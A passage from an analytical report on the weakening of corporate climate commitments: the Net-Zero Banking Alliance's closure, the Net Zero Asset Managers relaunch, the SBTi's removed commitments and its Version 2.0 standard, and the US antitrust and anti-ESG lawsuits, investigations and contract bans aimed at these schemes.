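On 27 August 2025, soon after UBS left, the NZBA's steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with a "framework initiative" and paused all other activities. It said the proposal responded to members' views and was the best way to keep supporting banks (UNEP FI (2025)). The members agreed, and the alliance, which still had about 120 member banks, stopped work on 3 October, four weeks before the original capital markets deadline.

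The target-setting guidance survived. UNEP FI published a fourth version in October 2025 that removes all references to the alliance and its signatories, according to ESG Dive (2025). Any bank can use the guidance, but there is no longer a list of banks that have promised to, and nobody expects a bank that doesn't use it to explain why.

Supporters of the change said it would bring in banks from emerging markets that had been unable to meet the old commitment (ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations*). That may be true, although the April guidance had already made the terms optional. An executive at Beneficial State Bank, a smaller California bank that had hoped to join, told Trellis that the bank would lose opportunities for "accountability and shared learning" because of the closure. Lucie Pinson of Reclaim Finance thought the alliance had been "doomed to fail" and had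 served mainly to ward off regulation.

A spokesperson said in October 2025 that banks would spend the next six to 12 months working out how to continue the work. A year later, UNEP FI's website listed no new alliance in the NZBA's place among its main banking programmes. The closest thing to a successor is an older scheme, the Principles for Responsible Banking, which UNEP FI's *Work Programme 2026* (2025) names as one of its two main frameworks. The Principles cover sustainability in general. Under the 2024 guidelines, signatories that had chosen climate as a priority had four years to set targets, compared with 18 months for NZBA members.

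### The asset managers' initiative

NZAM started in 2020 and had 330 signatories with $57.5 trillion in assets by October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative*. Asset managers invest other people's money, so they can pursue net zero only as far as their clients allow.

Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, left the initiative in December 2022, saying it wanted to make clear that it spoke independently. Its departure did not set off a wave of exits, and almost two years later the initiative was close to its largest size.

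BlackRock's exit in January 2025 had a much bigger effect than Vanguard's. The company cited confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials, according to SDG News. NZAM suspended its activities within days. BlackRock is larger than Vanguard, but the six big US banks had also just left their alliance and Trump was about to take office, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to BlackRock's size.

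During the suspension, NZAM stopped tracking signatories' actions and removed its commitment statement, member list and members' targets from its website, according to Ropes & Gray's *NZAM updates signatory requirements*. For more than a year, managers had little to belong to and could leave without attracting much attention. *NZAM Revived* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that about 80 signatories left between the pause and the relaunch, including Invesco, Capital Group and HSBC.

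NZAM announced new terms in October 2025 and relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 signatories. It no longer asks signatories to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Government's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025)). It says it removed the date to accommodate managers from more markets, and some governments do have net-zero dates later than 2050. The new statement cuts the commitments from ten to seven, which apply only where they are consistent with a manager's duties to clients and other legal obligations.

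The new terms are still more demanding than the banks' guidance of April 2025. According to IPE, signatories commit to setting near-term targets, publishing a plan, reporting every year and avoiding lobbying that undermines the initiative's goals. NZAM's *Frequently asked questions* recommends that they set targets within 12 months of joining and publish the plan within another 12. It encourages them to explain any commitment they don't implement. It also endorses three methods for setting targets, including the SBTi's, but managers may use another if they justify it.

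None of the world's nine largest asset managers joined the relaunch as a whole company. Vanguard can't, because a February 2026 lawsuit settlement bars it from such initiatives. But State Street, T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management kept their European businesses in, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches*. As with BlackRock's divided membership of Climate Action 100+, the terms alone can't explain why only their European businesses stayed.

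Client demand probably helped NZAM survive. Before the relaunch, more than 50 pension funds and other asset owners with $3.7 trillion publicly called on managers to take part, according to NZAM's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches with Global Investor Backing* (2026). That is small next to the $57.5 trillion that signatories managed in 2024, but managers can win or lose that money. Oil and power companies have no similar reason to prefer a bank in a climate alliance, and may well prefer one outside it. UBS's choices are consistent with this difference. The bank left the NZBA in August 2025, while its asset management arm is the largest signatory of the relaunched NZAM, ESG Dive reports. HSBC, however, left both.

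The NZBA closed with about 83 percent as many members as it had in October 2024, whereas NZAM relaunched with about 76 percent, so the number of departures doesn't explain why one closed and the other reopened. Who had the power to end each alliance may matter more. The NZBA's members could dissolve it themselves, and many may have preferred that to being the next to leave. Six organisations, most of them investor networks, founded NZAM, and managers must still belong to one of its partner networks to sign up. Those networks had their own reasons to keep the initiative going, and they could offer managers new terms and see who signed.

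## Register data on commitments removed by the SBTi

Companies can't vote to close the SBTi, as the banks did with their alliance, but any of them can miss its deadlines. On 7 March 2024 the SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of 239 companies as removed. The best known were Microsoft, Unilever, Walmart and Procter & Gamble (P&G), together worth more than $4 trillion, according to Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024). The SBTi's records show only that the companies had promised a net-zero target and that the SBTi had not validated or received one by the deadline, though news reports such as edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* presented the removals as the companies' own decision.

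### From commitment to removal

The 239 companies had joined Business Ambition for 1.5°C, a campaign that ran from June 2019 to October 2021. According to SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), a company could commit either to a near-term target, covering the next 5 to 10 years, or to both a near-term target and a long-term one that would bring it to net zero by 2050.

The SBTi usually counted the 24 months from the date of commitment, but it published its net-zero standard only in the campaign's last month. For companies with net-zero commitments, it instead counted from the day it began validating targets against the standard, which set the deadline at 31 January 2024. A company that joined at the start of the campaign had more than four years from its commitment to the deadline, but only a little over two years from the publication of the criteria.

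The SBTi introduced the "commitment removed" label on 31 January 2023, and a company can reverse it by having a target validated later. *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* reports that the SBTi previously deleted late companies without leaving any trace in the file that researchers download. The rise in recorded removals since 2023 is therefore partly due to a change in record-keeping.

### Reconciling the counts

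Reports of the March 2024 removals give different totals because they count different promises.

| Count | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 239 of 590 | Net-zero commitments removed, among companies that had made one | 41 percent |
| 239 of 1,045 | The same removals, among all companies that joined the campaign | 23 percent |
| 284 of 971 | All commitments removed, near-term or net-zero, among the companies the SBTi analysed | 29 percent |

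The figure of 590 is the right base for the net-zero promise, since many of the 1,045 companies never made one. Of the 590, 351 had set a net-zero target or were having one validated. The figure of 284, which BSR also uses, adds companies that had promised only a near-term target. (The SBTi's report puts the net-zero removals at 235 in one place, while SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024), a notice of the same day, gives 239.)

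A company could also count as both a success and a failure. The SBTi counted 818 of the 971 companies as having a target set or in validation, which together with the 284 removals makes 1,102. The two groups overlap because some companies set a near-term target but not the net-zero one. About 60 percent of the 239 did this. Only 153 of the 971 companies, or 16 percent, ended with no target of either kind.

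The SBTi left about 75 companies out of its analysis. Some had merged or were waiting for rules for their sector. Others "withdrew silently" during a grace period before the new label took effect, and these matter most here because they probably chose to leave. Counting all 75 as failures would have raised the share with no target from 16 to 22 percent.

### Reasons for missing the deadline

The claim that Scope 3 caused the removals comes from a survey that is easy to misread. In February 2024 the SBTi surveyed 981 participants in the campaign, and 239 replied (24 percent). The SBTi also removed 239 net-zero commitments, but the matching number is a coincidence. The respondents were a different group, and 84 percent of them had some kind of target. Among the respondents, 54 percent named Scope 3 as a barrier to setting a net-zero target, and 53 percent named uncertainty about future technology.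 The survey therefore shows what companies found difficult, including many that had set targets anyway.

Companies that missed the deadline received a separate form, and 62 returned it. The most common reason they gave was that the net-zero standard hadn't been published when they committed (20 companies), followed by doubts about whether they could achieve the target (15) and Scope 3 (13). About a fifth of these companies blamed Scope 3, compared with more than half of the survey's respondents. Like the survey's respondents, these companies chose to reply, and a company that had lost interest in the SBTi was unlikely to do so.

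Some companies had lost track of their commitments, and at least one updated its near-term target without realising that its net-zero commitment was about to expire.

Others complained that the criteria had changed after they joined. edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?* reports that many companies had been in the campaign for more than two years when the SBTi published guidance for emissions from forests, land and agriculture in September 2022. Companies in land-intensive sectors then needed an additional target. At least five companies told the SBTi that the changing requirements frustrated them, and one said the rules were changing "during the game". Even so, 13 of 14 food retailers set a target of some kind. Only 5 of 10 agricultural producers did, which suggests that the new rule was harder for companies with more of their business in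 farming, though the numbers are tiny.

Differences between other sectors also fit the idea that companies with higher compliance costs drop out first. Of 116 professional services firms, 107 set targets, compared with 2 of 6 airlines. But several late companies, including some airlines, said they were late because their sector lacked guidance, so the airlines may have been waiting for rules rather than avoiding them.

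The evidence for legal and political pressure is much weaker here than in the alliances. Fear of lawsuits over missed targets ranked low among the reasons in both the survey and the form. Neither list of answers included antitrust or political pressure, though, so companies had no easy way to report it. (US state officials only later began investigating the SBTi itself.)

Comparing countries gives a rough check on the role of US politics. The SBTi found the lowest rates of target-setting in Pakistan (5 of 18 companies), China (6 of 13) and India (13 of 19). US companies must therefore have done better than India's 68 percent, even though Republican officials had been attacking climate commitments since 2022. These rates count companies that set only a near-term target, so US politics might still have discouraged net-zero targets. But a shortage of data and expertise explains Pakistan's low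 rate better than pressure from US officials does.

### Missed deadlines and refusals

Microsoft's response shows why a removed commitment is a poor sign that a company rejects outside validation. Microsoft said in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* that the removal "in no way impacts" its goals, which it had not changed since 2020. It was still working with the SBTi and had a validated near-term target. A company that objected to outside validation in general would have had little reason to keep that target.

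Microsoft didn't explain why it had no validated net-zero target, but the SBTi's rules on removals may be part of the reason. Microsoft aims to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. A company can reach such a goal by buying enough removals, but the SBTi's limit on removals prevents it from meeting a net-zero target this way. In 2025 Microsoft told Trellis that it was particularly interested in the SBTi's rules on removals and residual emissions. It may have accepted outside validation but objected to this part of the criteria.

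The other three large companies gave different reasons. Walmart said it was still finishing its analysis of Scope 3 emissions, so it seems to have simply missed the deadline. P&G said it was still working with the SBTi and that the SBTi had validated its near-term targets covering Scope 3. Unilever blamed the difference between the SBTi's method and the IPCC's definition of net zero, yet it submitted new near-term targets at about the same time, including a 42 percent cut in emissions from ingredients, packaging, logistics and other Scope 3 activities.

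Intel gave the clearest refusal, telling Trellis in January 2024 that it had declined to take part because the standards gave no credit for past reductions or for emissions that customers avoid by using artificial intelligence. The count of removals leaves out companies that rejected the scheme without ever making a commitment, although it includes companies that lost track of a date.

### What the 239 companies did next

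When Trellis checked the register again in 2025, only 17 of the 239 companies, including British American Tobacco, Gap and S&P Global, had since gained validation for net-zero targets. Fourteen companies, among them Unilever and Johnson & Johnson, had gained validation for near-term targets. The 222 companies still without a validated net-zero target included United Airlines, the French utility EDF and the meat producer JBS. Some of them may have had targets under review, but the SBTi doesn't comment on pending submissions.

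The removals are harder to explain as mere lateness when so few of the companies came back. In early 2024, 92 percent of the 62 late companies that returned the SBTi's form said they still intended to submit targets. Many of them can't have completed the process by 2025, unless most had promised only near-term targets.

Several companies used other standards. Microsoft, P&G and Unilever belong to the Climate Pledge, which is looser than the SBTi, although its net-zero deadline of 2040 is ten years before the latest date the SBTi allows. Carrefour's new validator, the ACT Initiative, uses a method that the French government originally developed, and Carrefour has started using it to assess its French suppliers too. These choices fit the theory that companies shop for an easier certifier. But for most of the 222 companies, there is no public account of what they did instead. Seven of the ten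 that Trellis contacted didn't reply.

Some companies may have been waiting for the SBTi to finish revising its net-zero standard. Walmart, Microsoft and Unilever all told Trellis that they were following the revision. A company that expects easier criteria next year has a good reason not to submit a target this year, so announcing a revision can temporarily reduce participation.

Removals continued after March 2024. According to SLR Consulting's *Are science-based targets still working?*, nearly 800 companies had dropped commitments to set long-term net-zero targets under the SBTi's rules by June 2025. That total, too, probably includes both companies that were late and companies that withdrew deliberately.

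### Version 2.0 of the standard

The SBTi published the new standard on 11 June 2026, after surveying 323 companies and running tests with 50, Dyson reports. The SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, writes in the foreword to its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) that "Commitment is not the hardest part. Delivery is." Watson writes in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) that validation under the new standard starts in February 2027, but companies can keep using the old version until 31 January 2028.

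The table draws on the standard and on a comparison in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026). "Larger companies" are those in the SBTi's Category A, which covers large companies everywhere and medium-sized ones in high-income countries.

| Provision | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Near-term Scope 3 target | Required if Scope 3 is over 40 percent of emissions | Required for larger companies |
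| Transition plan | Not required | Required, with approval by the board |
| Phase-out of revenue tied to unabated fossil fuels | Not required | Commitment required where relevant |
| Outside assurance of starting emissions data | Not required | Required for larger companies |
| Assessment at the end of the target period | None | Required |

The best-efforts rule is the biggest change for a company that fears missing its target. A company can now miss its target and stay in the scheme if it used the means available to it, reported the barriers it faced and is working to overcome them. It then sets a new five-year target from its current emissions.

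Suppose a company emits 100 units in 2025 and must cut its emissions in a straight line to 10 units by 2050. It has to cut 3.6 units a year, which gives a target of 82 for 2030. If it still emits 95 units in 2030, its new line runs from 95 to 10, so it must cut 4.25 units a year and reach about 74 by 2035, compared with 64 on the original line. The company has to cut faster, but it never has to make up for the extra emissions.

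In the earlier example of a bank with a fixed target for 2030, a slow start raised the required cut from 5 to 9 units a year. The SBTi's method spreads the shortfall over the years to 2050, which removes much of the incentive to quit after falling behind but could also let a company fall behind repeatedly. The SBTi plans to set minimum progress criteria for companies that want to renew their targets, but the standard leaves these to a separate assurance manual. The strictness of the best-efforts rule will depend largely on that manual.

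For their near-term Scope 3 targets, companies can choose to cut total emissions, raise the share of their direct suppliers or customers that are moving toward net zero, or set separate targets for particular activities, such as buying lower-carbon steel. The target must cover every category that makes up at least 5 percent of a company's Scope 3 emissions, but a company may leave out some emissions it can't influence, such as those of independent franchises.

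Another exception covers emissions from customers' use of a company's products. If a company shows that none of the options can reasonably apply, it can address the same amount of emissions in another category or ask to leave them out of its near-term target. A company that asks to leave them out must set a long-term target for those emissions, publish a plan and report on them every year. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) calls this exception "tightly constrained". Hans and Mooldijk, of the research group NewClimate Institute, worry that some companies will use it to exclude these emissions altogether.

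Version 2.0 of the net-zero standard makes long-term targets optional, which changes less in practice than it does on paper. The old standard required a long-term target, but a company that didn't want one could use a separate set of near-term criteria. Version 2.0 replaces both documents, so the SBTi describes the optional target as continuity. The register supports this, since about three-quarters of the companies with validated targets in August 2026 had no validated net-zero target. But under the new rules, a company with only a near-term target meets the "net-zero standard". About 60 percent of the 239 companies had kept near-term targets, and they would no longer be missing a required part of the standard.

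### Retreat or improvement

Hans and Mooldijk argue that Version 2.0 is a retreat, although they call it a "mature framework". They say companies in the same industry will be able to set such different targets that validation may no longer separate ambitious companies from those that do the minimum, and that the SBTi could end up recruiting as many companies as possible instead of identifying leaders. They also criticise the SBTi for dropping a rule from earlier drafts that would have required large electricity users to match their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour. Version 2.0 requires these users to report how much they match but sets no minimum.

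One of Hans and Mooldijk's examples suggests that the problem is older than Version 2.0. Under the previous version, the SBTi validated targets from the fast-fashion company Shein and from H&M as aligned with 1.5°C, despite what they consider large differences in the quality of the two companies' climate strategies. The old standard was stricter about long-term targets, but outsiders could already learn little from its label about which company was doing more.

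The SBTi argues that it is asking companies for more evidence. Larger companies must now have an outside party check their starting emissions and later progress. From 2035 they must also support carbon removals equal to at least 1 percent of their emissions. The SBTi confirms that a transition plan contains the required parts but doesn't judge whether the plan would work, and it relies on the companies and their assurance providers for the accuracy of the data.

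Version 2.0 therefore relaxes what companies must promise and achieve, but requires them to disclose more. The relaxed terms also take effect first. According to Watson, companies with existing targets can use the best-efforts approach right away, while most of the new obligations apply only when a company submits targets under Version 2.0. If participation rises in 2026 and 2027, that will show how companies respond to easier terms, but it will be weak evidence that they accept outside assurance. Participation after January 2028 will be a better test, because companies can no longer choose the old version.

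### Growth and the mix of participants

The SBTi had approved 315 targets when the campaign began in June 2019. The number of companies with validated targets roughly doubled in each of the three years to 2023. Growth has since slowed, though the base is much larger. The SBTi put the rise in corporate target-setting at 40 percent in 2025, in a headline on its *Business Ambition for 1.5°C*. The register as a whole had reached 14,079 companies by late August 2026.

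Validated net-zero targets grew quickly too, from about 500 in November 2023 to 2,766 in August 2026. Submissions of net-zero targets more than doubled in 2024, the year the SBTi removed the 239 commitments, a spokesperson told Trellis. The removals may have lost the scheme some applicants, but they clearly didn't cause a collapse.

The SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of Microsoft, Unilever, Walmart and P&G on the same day in 2024, and other companies kept submitting targets. Most of the 239 companies with removed commitments had kept some connection to the SBTi, so others had less reason to see the removals as a walkout. By contrast, Zurich had already left the insurers' alliance when Swiss Re did, and many of the remaining members followed within days.

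Stricter criteria seem to have affected which companies take part more than how many. In the campaign, companies in sectors such as aviation and farming dropped out more often, while service firms mostly stayed. The SBTi's headline for 2025 also describes Asia as emerging, so some recent growth comes from a region far from the US political dispute. Version 2.0 may continue the shift by making Scope 3 targets optional for small companies everywhere and for medium-sized ones in lower-income countries.

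A rising number of participants can also hide the loss of large ones, because the register counts Walmart and a small supplier as one company each. Most large US companies still disclose climate targets. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34 percent in the broader Russell 3000. A large company that leaves the SBTi can still publish its own target, but investors and customers then have to judge for themselves whether the target is adequate.

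## Legal records of antitrust and anti-ESG pressure

By November 2026, no US court had decided whether joining a climate alliance broke the law. State officials had sent letters and subpoenas, and 13 states had sued three asset managers, one of which had settled. Companies that cited antitrust risk when they left were responding to the possibility of a ruling against them. The likelihood of such a ruling depended on what the members had promised one another.

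### How the antitrust rule works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must show that companies agreed with one another and that their agreement unreasonably restrained trade in a particular market. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas applied the statute to climate alliances in *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), which let a lawsuit against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard go ahead.

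The agreement can be tacit, but there is no agreement if three banks stop lending to coal mines in the same month because each thinks coal is a bad investment. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement, such as a recorded phone call, must add facts, known as plus factors, that make independent decisions less likely. Kernodle's examples include a shared motive, an exchange of sensitive information, and conduct that would hurt a company acting alone but benefit it if its rivals did the same. Climate commitments often fit the last example, since a bank that turns away coal clients loses them to rivals that don't.

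Courts treat a few types of agreement as unlawful in themselves, or "per se", including agreements among competitors to fix prices or reduce their own output. In these cases, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Courts judge nearly all other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining the companies' market power and the agreement's effect on prices, output or quality. Helping the climate is not a defence under either test. Kernodle wrote that even well-intentioned moral motives are "no excuse for antitrust violations".

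Courts usually judge standard setting under the rule of reason. Kernodle discusses an earlier case about the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that licensed its logo for use on products that met its quality standards. The appeals court held that the practice was not unlawful per se, because manufacturers could still sell products without the logo and customers could still buy them.

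### Three designs under the rule

Suppose eight competing banks sign a pledge not to finance new coal mines. The agreement is in writing, so a plaintiff wouldn't need plus factors to prove they agreed. Banks sell loans, and a joint promise not to make a certain kind looks much like competitors reducing their own output. A court might still choose the rule of reason, since judges reserve the per se rule for restraints they know well. The banks' share of coal lending would then matter a lot, because a coal company that can easily borrow elsewhere has lost little. This pledge is the riskiest of the three designs, which helps explain why Race to Zero removed its "no new coal projects" sentence within months. An agreement among AI developers to slow their work would raise a similar question.

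Now suppose the eight banks adopt a common method for measuring financed emissions, but each chooses its own target and clients. A plaintiff would have to show that the common method concealed a tacit agreement on lending, and that this agreement raised prices or reduced supply. The NZBA's guidelines roughly fit this description. The insurers' protocol did too, but it set a minimum cut of 34 percent for members that chose an emissions target, so a plaintiff could point to a common result as well as a common method.

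Publishing the targets carries a separate, smaller risk. Competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging information, especially about future plans, even if they don't agree on prices or output. A bank's 2030 target for coal lending reveals something about its plans to rivals, though much less precisely than a list of interest rates would.

In the third design, one bank pays a validator to check its target. The bank's contract is with the validator, not a competitor, and the bank can keep lending without the validator's approval, much as a manufacturer could sell products without the petroleum institute's logo. A plaintiff could still allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the validator is the hub and each rival signs its own contract with it because the rival knows the others are signing too. To prove this, the plaintiff needs evidence of an understanding among the rivals themselves.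 Such evidence would be hard to find among companies in hundreds of different industries, but easier to find if a standard required every bank to stop the same business by the same date.

### The records and their legal weight

| Date | Record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 23 state attorneys general write to members of the insurers' alliance | Allegation |
| June to December 2024 | House Judiciary Committee reports and letters | Allegation |
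| November 2024 | Texas and other states sue BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard | Allegation |
| July and August 2025 | Florida subpoenas the SBTi, and 23 states write to it | Allegation |
| August 2025 | Kernodle lets most of the states' lawsuit proceed | Ruling, but not on whether the companies broke the law |
| February 2026 | Vanguard settles | Settlement |
| Reported November 2026 | Kernodle's court narrows the lawsuit | Ruling, but not on whether the companies broke the law |

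The attorneys general treated the insurers' protocol as a step toward a joint boycott. The insurers could have answered that it only gave them a set of methods to choose from. No court ruled on which interpretation was correct before the alliance closed.

The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee took up the same theory in 2024. Its staff published a report that June accusing Climate Action 100+ and its largest members of acting as a "climate cartel". In July the committee wrote to more than 130 US companies and pension funds about their part in the group, and in December it wrote to dozens of asset managers about NZAM. The committee's Democrats rejected the antitrust theory. A congressional committee can demand documents and publish what it finds, but it can't rule that anyone broke the law or impose a fine.

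### Texas against the asset managers

The lawsuit was a more serious threat because a court could order the companies to pay. The states filed it on 27 November 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*. The states allege that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard used their shares to make coal companies produce less, and that the managers' membership of NZAM and Climate Action 100+ was part of the scheme. Together the three managers owned about 25 to 34 percent of each of seven of the nine coal producers in the case. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the states.

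Besides Section 1, the states rely on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquiring or using shares in ways that may substantially lessen competition. Section 7 exempts investors who hold shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. The asset managers said this exemption covered them. Assuming the states' allegations were true, Kernodle disagreed, because the managers had allegedly joined climate initiatives, publicly repeated their goals, and then voted against coal company directors or pressed the companies' management.

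A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage must assume that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true. Even so, Kernodle called the question of an agreement "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of one, and he wrote that joining an alliance announces a commitment to the public but not necessarily to the other signatories. He let the claim go ahead on circumstantial evidence. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined NZAM on the same day and State Street a few weeks later, all three had a moral and perhaps a financial motive, and they had allegedly pressed coal companies to disclose future output. He declined to apply the per se rule because nobody had previously brought a case against investors accused of agreeing to restrict output in another industry.

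The managers compared the alliances to ordinary trade associations like the petroleum institute. Kernodle rejected the comparison because the alliances asked their signatories for commitments and pursued goals that threatened the whole coal industry. The institute's logo affected only products that failed a quality test. But he wrote that he was not suggesting the alliances were themselves "the venue of an illegal agreement", and neither alliance is a defendant. Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor, thought the ruling didn't prove wrongdoing but was a sign that courts may see net-zero collaborations as potentially anticompetitive, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Victor Flatt examines BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street coal antitrust case* (2025).

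Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, not to use its shares to direct companies' business strategies, and not to threaten to sell its holdings in order to influence them, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It also promised to provide the states with documents and witnesses for their case against the other two managers. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (2026) permanently ends the case against Vanguard but contains no finding of wrongdoing.

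BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the lawsuit, and in March they asked the court to reject part of it on the written claims alone (Climate Litigation Database). They argued that the path from their investments to household electricity bills ran through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). The court agreed in part, narrowing the lawsuit but letting Iowa and Nebraska keep claims on behalf of their residents who buy electricity (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

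### Did the alliances restrict output?

Critics say the alliances made energy more expensive. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Paxton Secures Historic, Industry-Changing Agreement with Vanguard* describes a "BlackRock-led cartel" that raised the price of coal, and with it the price of electricity, while claiming to help the environment.

The states support this with production figures for 2019 to 2022. The price of thermal coal, which power plants burn, rose by 25.5 percent, while the coal companies in the case cut their output by 19.2 percent. In the Powder River Basin, a large coal region, the price rose by 21.2 percent and the same companies' output fell by 18.2 percent, but privately held producers raised theirs by 6.1 percent. The private producers serve as a rough comparison group because the three asset managers owned no shares in them. But private and public producers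 may also differ in contracts, costs and debts.

The starting year makes a large difference. Both sides agree that output fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, at least partly because of the pandemic, and the managers say that it rose overall from 2020 to 2022. If so, the whole net decline came before any of the three joined NZAM in 2021. The states reply that 2019 output was normal for the market, and that companies free of pressure would have returned to that level once prices soared. Kernodle accepted the states' starting year for the time being, without resolving the dispute.

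The managers deny that they tried to influence coal output. Their lawyer called the claims "unprecedented", "unsound" and "unsupported" at a hearing in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025).

*Guilt by (Climate) Association* (Hanawalt and Fitch, 2026) gives the fullest legal defence. It argues that the states confuse emissions with output. A cartel raises prices by selling less of something that customers want, and nobody buys greenhouse gases from a coal company. In principle, a company could meet a net-zero pledge by buying offsets while mining as much coal as before. The states answer that a coal company has "no realistic path" to lower emissions except producing less. Hanawalt and Fitch point out that the states cite no evidence for this, and that attorneys general from 12 of the 13 states had recently praised President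 Trump's promotion of "clean coal".

Hanawalt and Fitch also accuse the states of misreading the alliances' documents. The states say NZAM expected its signatories to immediately stop supporting companies that expand coal production. Hanawalt and Fitch found that this was one of five options, and that another was to phase out coal investments on no fixed schedule. A signatory with five options has much more room to decide independently. Still, they acknowledge a concern about a handful of large firms steering US energy policy without being accountable to voters.

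The argument about offsets may be legally sound, but it is awkward for the alliances. If members could reach net zero without any reduction in coal, their pledges were worth less to the climate than they appeared. Climate Action 100+ itself wrote that under net zero "coal production declines towards zero", and the states quoted this against the managers. Alliances are therefore easiest to defend in court when their commitments are shallow, as Downs and colleagues use the word.

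Courts have also been sceptical of antitrust claims from the other political side. Michigan sued oil companies, alleging that they raised prices by colluding to delay the shift to clean energy. In September 2026 a court dismissed the case because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused the overcharges (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). Texas and its allies will have to prove a similar link between the managers' conduct and what consumers paid.

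Hanawalt and Fitch list the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other jurisdictions whose competition authorities, unlike those in the United States, have endorsed some cooperation among competitors on sustainability. This difference supports BlackRock's explanation for moving its Climate Action 100+ membership to its international business.

### Investigations of the SBTi

In July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, subpoenaed the SBTi and CDP, the environmental disclosure body that helped found it. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel* (2025) announced that his office would examine whether they had coerced companies into disclosing proprietary data and paying for access. Part of the investigation rests on a consumer protection theory, which requires no agreement among competitors. Trellis'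 *Florida attorney general subpoenas CDP and SBTi* (2025) reports that the office also wanted to know whether the two organisations misrepresented how objective their data was and sold services that improved companies' scores. A validator that charges the companies it checks is open to this accusation even if it carefully avoids antitrust problems.

On 8 August Iowa's attorney general and 22 others wrote to the SBTi about its new standard for financial institutions, suggesting that it formed an agreement to cut off funding and insurance to the oil and gas industry, according to ESG Today's *23 State Coalition Warns SBTi, Financial Firms Over Antitrust Risk*. The letter, as quoted by the conservative outlet Townhall, uses the hub-and-spoke theory when it says that members who submit goals to the SBTi "appear to have banded together". The SBTi validates companies one at a time and they don't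 vote on its rules, so calling them "members" makes the theory sound stronger. But banks that all follow one standard on oil and gas finance are easier to portray as a group than the SBTi's customers in general.

Trellis' *SBTi’s new financial industry guidelines draw anti-ESG scrutiny* (2025) reports that the letter asked for a reply by 8 September but lacked the legal force of Florida's subpoenas. In *The Climate Cartel* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that enforcement could also reach companies that adopt targets or have them validated. It is unclear how either inquiry ended.

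The SBTi's register kept growing through the following year, which suggests that an investigation deters a validator's customers less than it deters an alliance's members. But the register covers companies worldwide, so it could have grown even if some US banks stayed away.

### Bans on public contracts

Antitrust cases are slow and hard to win. State laws that deny public business to companies with certain climate policies work faster, because an official only has to decide that a company is boycotting an industry. Texas keeps a list of such companies and excludes them from state investments and contracts. According to Kelley Drye, several states have passed laws to restrict or penalise contracts with firms they consider to be discriminating against certain industries.

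Antitrust rules give a bank a reason to leave an alliance, because leaving reduces its antitrust exposure. A contract ban also gives it a reason to drop its own coal policy.

The American Sustainable Business Council challenged the Texas law, arguing that it punished companies for their speech and associations and that its main terms were too vague for companies to know whether it applied to them. Alan Albright, a federal judge appointed by Trump, held that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments, and he barred Texas from enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Fossil Fuels Ruling May Be a Step Back for 'Anti-ESG' Laws*. The ruling does not bind other states with similar laws, and it came after the big US banks had left the NZBA.

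### The cost of being investigated

A company can leave an alliance for legal reasons even if it is sure it would win in court. Suppose a bank values its membership at $2 million a year, and an investigation would cost it $10 million in lawyers' fees and staff time. If the bank puts the chance of an investigation in the coming year at 25 percent, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and it should leave. That figure assumes the bank has no chance of losing. US law lets successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so a 1 percent chance of a $500 million judgment would add $5 million to the expected cost.

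Vanguard's settlement fits this reasoning. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and people familiar with the matter said it settled to avoid tens of millions of dollars in legal fees and to get rid of the "distraction", according to a news report reprinted in *Don’t Mess with Texas* on the blog Instapundit. The $29.5 million payment is roughly 25 cents for every $100,000 of the about $12 trillion Vanguard manages. Vanguard may also have doubted that it would win, though no company in its position would say so.

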